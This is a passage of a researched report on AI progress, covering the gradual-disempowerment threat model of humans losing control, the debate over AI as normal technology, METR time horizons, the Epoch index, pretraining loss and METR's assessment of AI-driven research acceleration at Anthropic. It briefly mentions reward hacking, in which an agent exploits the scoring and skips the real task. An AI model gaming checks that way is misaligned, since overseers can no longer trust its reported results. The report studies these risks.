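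That is roughly the pace in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, where growth is about ten times the business-as-usual rate of 2% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have also reviewed how AGI could speed up growth. Someone can accept the mechanism without expecting full automation soon. Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

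Shortages of land and minerals could stop this growth, since nobody can manufacture more of them in the same way. Korinek and Suh find that such shortages lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages. Workers would then compete with machines for jobs without getting the abundance that the machines were supposed to bring.

Low wages do not by themselves end human control. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household owns all the capital and supplies all the labour, so when wages collapse it still receives all of a much larger output. The model shows how people could stop earning a living through work, but it assumes that they own the machines and that the machines serve them. A theory of lost control has to explain how those conditions could change.

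### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed theory of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, though far from perfectly. People steer these institutions openly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also have to treat people tolerably well because they cannot function without people. A café owner does not need to care about customers to sell them good coffee, and customers can pay because someone else needs their labour.

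States depend on people. They need taxpayers, so they benefit when citizens are productive. They need educated workers, which has given even autocracies a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as countries where such investment helped bring about democracy two generations later. States also need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Soldiers may stop protecting a government that mistreats their families.

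AI could remove these dependencies one after another. A state that taxes the profits of automated companies needs less revenue from its citizens' work, and one with automated surveillance and weapons needs fewer people willing to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Such states have been less accountable to their citizens, partly because they can buy the loyalty of elites and the military without taxing everyone else.

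Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if its human followers fared badly.

Competition makes the process hard to refuse. A company whose managers review every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, assuming the AI decides at least as well. A country that keeps officers in charge of every military action may fear a rival that does not. Each decision to delegate can be sensible by itself, and each AI system can do exactly what its owner asked. Families and employers may also invest less in training people for work that AI will probably take over, which makes it even easier to choose AI later.

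Losing influence in one area can then weaken people in others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, as tobacco companies once used their money to shape policy and public attitudes. The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would solve the economic problem but make citizens depend on the state they used to fund. They would have to place more trust in a government that has less need of them.

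Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, which would be enough to end the human-led era, people may be richer and healthier than today but control less and less of what happens. Similarly, many Indigenous cultures in North America have produced flourishing art while remaining marginal in the states around them. In the severe one, people struggle to get land, energy or food because automated industries can pay more for them.

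### Property, votes, law and consumer choice

Owning the machines seems to be people's most direct protection, because owners can live on the profits and tell the machines what to do. But ownership is a legal claim, and governments have seized property before. Ownership is also very unequal, so it might protect only a small number of shareholders. If a few hundred owners of automated companies ruled, people would still be in control, but the rulers would no longer need anyone else's work, or perhaps anyone else's consent.

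Owners could also lose control of their property while still owning it, by delegating its management to AI systems. Suppose people manage half of all wealth and earn 5% a year, AI systems manage the other half and earn 10%, and all earnings are reinvested. After 30 years, people would manage about a fifth of the total, although nobody had taken anything from them. If the AI systems earned 30%, the human-managed share would fall to about a tenth in ten years. With ordinary differences in profit, competition would therefore take decades to shift control to AI. A shift within a few years would require AI to have an enormous advantage or owners to switch to it voluntarily.

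A person's vote counts the same whether or not they work, and legislators could tax or restrict AI while voters still have power over them. Kulveit and colleagues respond that elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws. The comparison with oil states does not settle how likely this is. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still needs its citizens as workers and taxpayers, so its experience does not show what happens when a state needs them for almost nothing.

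Law can keep particular decisions in human hands. Korinek and Suh cite priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work a society might choose not to automate even if it could. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible. Slowing automation would also help workers, but it would give up a growing share of potential output. That loss matters most between rival countries, since a country that accepts slower growth may worry about one that doesn't. A human judge also offers less protection if the laws become so complicated that the judge needs AI to understand them.

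Consumers might likewise pay extra for human teachers, nurses or musicians. This would support incomes, but consumers would have less to spend if most of them lost their wages. Demand for human workers in these jobs also would not give people any influence over automated banks, power grids or armies.

These protections are real, but most of them require people to act while they still have bargaining power. The theory therefore gives stronger support for the direction of change than for its speed. Kulveit and colleagues give no date in their main claims. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. A long halt in that progress would therefore block the gradual route too.

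### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions remained in control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and people and companies deciding to adopt those products. Organisations then have to adapt. Factories, for example, gained the most from electricity only after their owners reorganised them around it.

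Each stage has its own delays. Passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work, and a tool that invents one in fifty of the cases it cites is dangerous in court. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. Improving a model does not authorize it to prescribe drugs or sign contracts, so they think institutions would keep their influence even if AI became able to improve itself.

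*AI as Normal Technology* expects people's work to change a great deal. In a slide presentation with the same title, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. He uses radiology to argue that better AI need not eliminate a profession. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan knows of no specific ability that anyone has identified to explain this. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Radiology is good evidence that a profession can survive after machines learn to read images well, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could also talk to patients, consult colleagues and plan treatment.

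Narayanan's claim has become more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture to AI researchers, he said the framework would hold "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had said it would hold even then. He still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he urges researchers to set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI. In October he defended the general view in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

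The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Staff can start using a general model before their institution has a policy on it, because the model needs little special training or equipment.

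This shows that AI can spread quickly, but using AI is different from giving it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can still reject the answer. The AI Futures Project makes a stronger point about who needs to adopt AI for the world to change, naming AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology best and can use a new model immediately. If that use produced superintelligence, the companies could use it to persuade officials to remove other obstacles, and slow adoption by hospitals would then offer little protection.

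The two sides also disagree about whether people could go on supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, and that the best human teams are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why that limit would be at the human level, since better methods have repeatedly produced better human forecasters. If people remain competitive at such judgements, they can tell when an AI's plan is bad, but otherwise they could keep formal control while approving plans they cannot assess.

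For now, people still direct the work by setting its goals, as Narayanan expects them to keep doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff at the company give Claude a goal but no longer have to give it a method, and that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still has large gaps. But because staff used to specify the method too, the part of the work that AI cannot take over has already shrunk.

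### Research outside AI

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total capacity for cognitive work grows about 25-fold a year, through more training, more chips to run models on and better algorithms. At that rate, AI labour equal to 1% of the human research effort would grow to a quarter of it after one year and more than six times it after two.

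The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster AI labour is growing. The figure for AI includes the benefits of better computing, while the figure for people is a simple headcount, even though human researchers also get better computers and software. The causes of AI's growth also depend on one another, so if algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably buy fewer chips. Even so, the gap between 4% and 25-fold growth is so large that AI labour could grow far more slowly than estimated and still overtake human labour quickly.

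A more serious objection is that much of science consists of waiting for experimental results, and the steps AI can't speed up limit the overall gain, as they do in AI research. If patient trials take six of the ten years needed to develop a drug, and AI can't shorten them, it could make development at most 1.7 times faster, far short of the tenfold gain needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor add that experiments on people and societies can cause harm, so the public will not, and should not, accept an unlimited number of them. They point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because each stage of road testing had to prove safe before testing could expand.

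The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because the software needed far more experience than a person does, and AI that learned from fewer examples would need fewer tests. AI could also help choose more informative experiments and run many at once. Parallel work would speed up fields where researchers search through many independent possibilities, such as new materials. It would help less where each experiment depends on the last, or where the result itself takes years, as with a drug meant to slow ageing. Running more experiments also requires building laboratories, equipment and robots.

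Progress outside AI is therefore likely to be very uneven, with software and theory far ahead of medicine and heavy industry. It could still strain human control before reaching the full tenfold pace, because legislatures, courts and elections work at human speed. At ten times the present pace, a government would face forty years' worth of new technology in a four-year term, and ministers who could not keep up would have a strong reason to let AI decide.

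## Trends in benchmark scores, task length and training

How soon governments might face that kind of pressure depends partly on how fast AI is improving and whether that improvement is speeding up. Researchers have tried to measure this by the length of tasks AI can complete, a combined index of benchmark scores, and how well models predict text. All three measures show rapid progress, but they give different estimates of how much it sped up in 2026.

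### Task length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon because ordinary benchmark scores show little about what a model could do at work. An employer can't tell from a 60% score on a coding test which jobs to hand over. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person to complete.

METR first pays people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people have about five years' relevant experience on average, and that the time for a task is normally the geometric mean of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, t. A curve of this kind has the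 form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 0.5. For a one-hour task, (1/16)^0.5 is 0.25, so the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. This agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only one hour. Real gaps are about as large. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

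A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

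GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and GPT-4 had one of about five minutes in 2023. That is roughly seven doublings in 49 months, or one every seven months. Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's paper, gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is about 12 hours, so the doubling time since o3 in April 2025 was less than four months.

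Part of the 2024 speed-up in AI time horizons may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons rose through this range between early 2024 and early 2025. But this can't explain the fast growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes.

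### From hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month, if their results carried over to real work. The date depends heavily on how quickly the length of tasks AI can do doubles. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 12-hour tasks to month-long ones takes about 3.8 doublings. That is 15 months if each doubling takes four months, and 27 months if each takes seven.

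It also depends on the starting point, which METR knows only roughly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The table counts forward from the model's release in February 2026.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes four months | Date if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
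| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 5.0 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 66 hours (high end) | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 1 hour (80% success) | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

At the central estimate, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 11 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by a further 14 to 25 months. The higher threshold matters because an employer would not leave a month's work to an agent that fails half the time.

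A steady doubling time is an assumption. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives a common argument that it will shorten: an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. But those models had horizons of at most about an hour, so the comparison is a poor test of an argument about tasks lasting weeks.

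The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing tenfold a year, but predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies at first used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, it can't keep growing much faster than their total computing power.

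### Measuring the longest tasks

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. Long tasks are expensive to create and to time, so the test includes few of them. In the January 2026 version, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest. If a model completes nearly every task, METR can't tell whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 60. In May 2026, when it added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, METR began warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

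METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

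In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original collection. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. The test extends the range that METR can measure, but it still depends on estimates of how long people would take.

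### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the time-horizon chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many office workers. Its first objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR designs most of them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no computer can score. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

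METR has tested several parts of this objection. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as unclear goals and changing conditions, and found that agents did worse on the messier ones. But scores on the messier tasks did not improve noticeably more slowly. When METR later judged agents' output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance was substantially lower. A third study, on other kinds of work, found similar exponential growth from different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

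These results are stronger evidence for the direction of the trend than for the dates in the table. If horizons on messy work are 16 times shorter but also double every four months, they lag by four doublings, or 16 months. If each doubling takes seven months, the lag is 28 months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with far shorter ones from work inside OpenAI and Google. He believes the gap is large and growing.

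Companies may also train their models for what the tests measure. If they concentrate on tasks that a computer can score, and METR also uses such tasks, scores will rise faster than general ability. METR checks runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, but that check can't detect this problem, which can arise even when no agent cheats.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

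A single set of tasks becomes useless once models solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks, using a method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b, plus a number a for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

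A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. When a is 1, a model one unit better scores 73% and a model three units better scores 95%. Because different models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can place an old model tested only on easy benchmarks on the same scale as a new one tested only on hard benchmarks. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

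The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend analysis, which is about 70% of the difference between those two models. Epoch's list of record scores shows close to the same pace, from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The *Epoch Brief* of November 2026 then reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

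The record score rose at about 23 points a year from March to November, reaching 174. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 168. This suggests faster progress in 2026, but two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the March score was itself uncertain, with an interval of 156 to 161.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured pace of progress. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which Todd guesses contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. A record score does not mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

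### Has progress accelerated?

The growth models predict acceleration if AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for this acceleration in four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents constant progress. Another used one line for ordinary models and a second for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The most extreme curve rose to infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can fit past data well by accident, so Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. For its own index, it fitted the curves to data up to June 2024, measured how far their predictions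 were from the scores over the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated this.

Epoch found that three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of lines, one for the period before reasoning models arrived in 2024 and one for the period after, predicted these three best. The measures jumped suddenly when the models arrived, then improved two to three times faster than before. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer at about the same time, so Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes.

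Unlike the other three measures, WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch thinks developers had not trained models for these conditions. This is some evidence that progress sped up mainly where companies directed their training, but it is weak because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

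A change from one steady rate to a faster one is much less dramatic than an intelligence explosion, in which the rate keeps rising. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), argues for the less dramatic interpretation. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI agents were now accelerating research everywhere, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. Anthropic may instead have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

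### Pretraining loss

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and later train it with reinforcement learning. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for a quarter. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

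Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI regards prediction loss as the central measure of AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code held out of their training. The main figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at between 0.68 and 0.70.

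Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

Cotra and colleagues find this surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, suggest a slowdown. They also call for more data. The fit uses only released models, and the steep part covers less than a year. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's test sample is small and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement.

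OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also distort the graph. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so models released after the change look worse than they are. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, progress before 2026 was faster than the graph shows, and the true ratio is less than seven. But a change made in 2024 could not by itself have caused a break in 2026.

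OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the break coincides with a model that followed two years in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, only twice the rate before the break. A long stall followed by a rapid recovery could produce that pattern even if AI did none of the research.

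Loss also fails to reflect much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons grew from minutes to hours, mostly because of later stages of training. The reverse may have happened in 2026, when loss fell sharply but benchmark scores did not depart from their trend as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. A model could then be much better at predicting text without improving as much on long tasks, where it can think at length.

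Data from other companies would help show whether progress is accelerating generally or OpenAI is catching up. Anthropic released its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. OpenAI's next few models will also provide evidence. If the company was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used its backlog of ideas. If AI is already driving pretraining research, the fast decline should continue through 2027.

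## METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

Models improved faster in 2026, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from AI doing research, because that depends on internal details such as how many people each company hired and how many chips it gave to each team. In the autumn METR examined Anthropic's records of these details. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic then removed most of the supporting evidence from the published version.

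### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It also studied measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and the company's forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

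The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders date progress by product launches, but a model can help with research inside the company well before its launch, and some models never launch. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could instead use the day most employees got access to a model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the scores Anthropic gave it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, though it provided more than METR had expected.

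Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

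Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. Brinsa reports that METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR cautions that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

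### Twice as fast, with a wide margin

Most of the METR team thought that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that can be graded. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report METR's estimates, which vary considerably with the method.

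| What METR estimated | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from the choice of which models to include and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed.

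That assumption matters because an index of ability has no natural unit. When a new model solves a benchmark that the previous one could not, the size of the gain depends on how much harder researchers assume that benchmark is than those the old model could solve. The harder they assume it is, the larger the gain and the faster progress looks at the top of the scale. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

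The comparison may also overstate the speed-up because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so some of the later increase may be a recovery. The same problem makes OpenAI's pretraining losses hard to interpret. The lower figure for all developers is also consistent with a recovery at Anthropic. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

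The unreleased models are evidence against the idea that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up. The newer internal models continue the faster trend, and they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Some well-informed people had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

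### How much AI contributed

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress had doubled, AI's share alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased training compute faster than before, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

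The 80% figure is much harder to assess than the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of how much of the speed-up came from AI. In the published interviews, one researcher told METR that programming an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI they now tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

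METR also saw informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to say how much faster AI made them. The average answer for the best internal model in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who finishes a day's programming in 40 minutes may still wait a week for the experiment to run, so staff could program 12 times faster while the company as a whole speeds up much less.

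METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This matters because, in the growth models, shortages of data or computing power could stop the loop of AI improving AI. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks as well.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July 2026 version. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that AI's automation of research is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

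In the document for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's overall judgement supports that view, but METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic was slower for part of that period, twice its average pace would be less than twice its fastest sustained pace.

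The company had been more cautious in August. In the public version of its risk report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", as Brinsa recounts.

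METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February report and accepted its conclusion about risk, but not its argument. METR found that a staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. By the autumn, METR believed it was seeing such an acceleration.

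Anthropic stands to gain financially from METR's finding, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. Investors may pay more for a company whose AI speeds up its own research, since that suggests a growing lead over competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Anthropic also supplied the data and decided what METR could publish.

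METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. A finding of rapid acceleration could impress Anthropic's investors, but it also invites regulation and brings the company closer to its own threshold. That may help to explain why the public wording in August was more reassuring than the private estimate. A company intent on impressing investors would have had little reason to play the number down. Anthropic's financial interest is therefore a weak reason to think METR's conclusion is wrong, though it is a stronger reason to let other evaluators see the same data.

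### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra argues that a twelvefold gain in people's own work is consistent with only a doubling of the pace of progress, because AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double progress overall.

The calculation begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, twice from more chips and twice from better algorithms. At twice the pace, it would double eight times a year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so more chips would still provide two doublings and better algorithms would have to provide six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had provided two thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the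 size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step asks how much extra research labour this would take. Since researchers also need experiment compute, the answer depends on how much each input matters. If they matter equally, then

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

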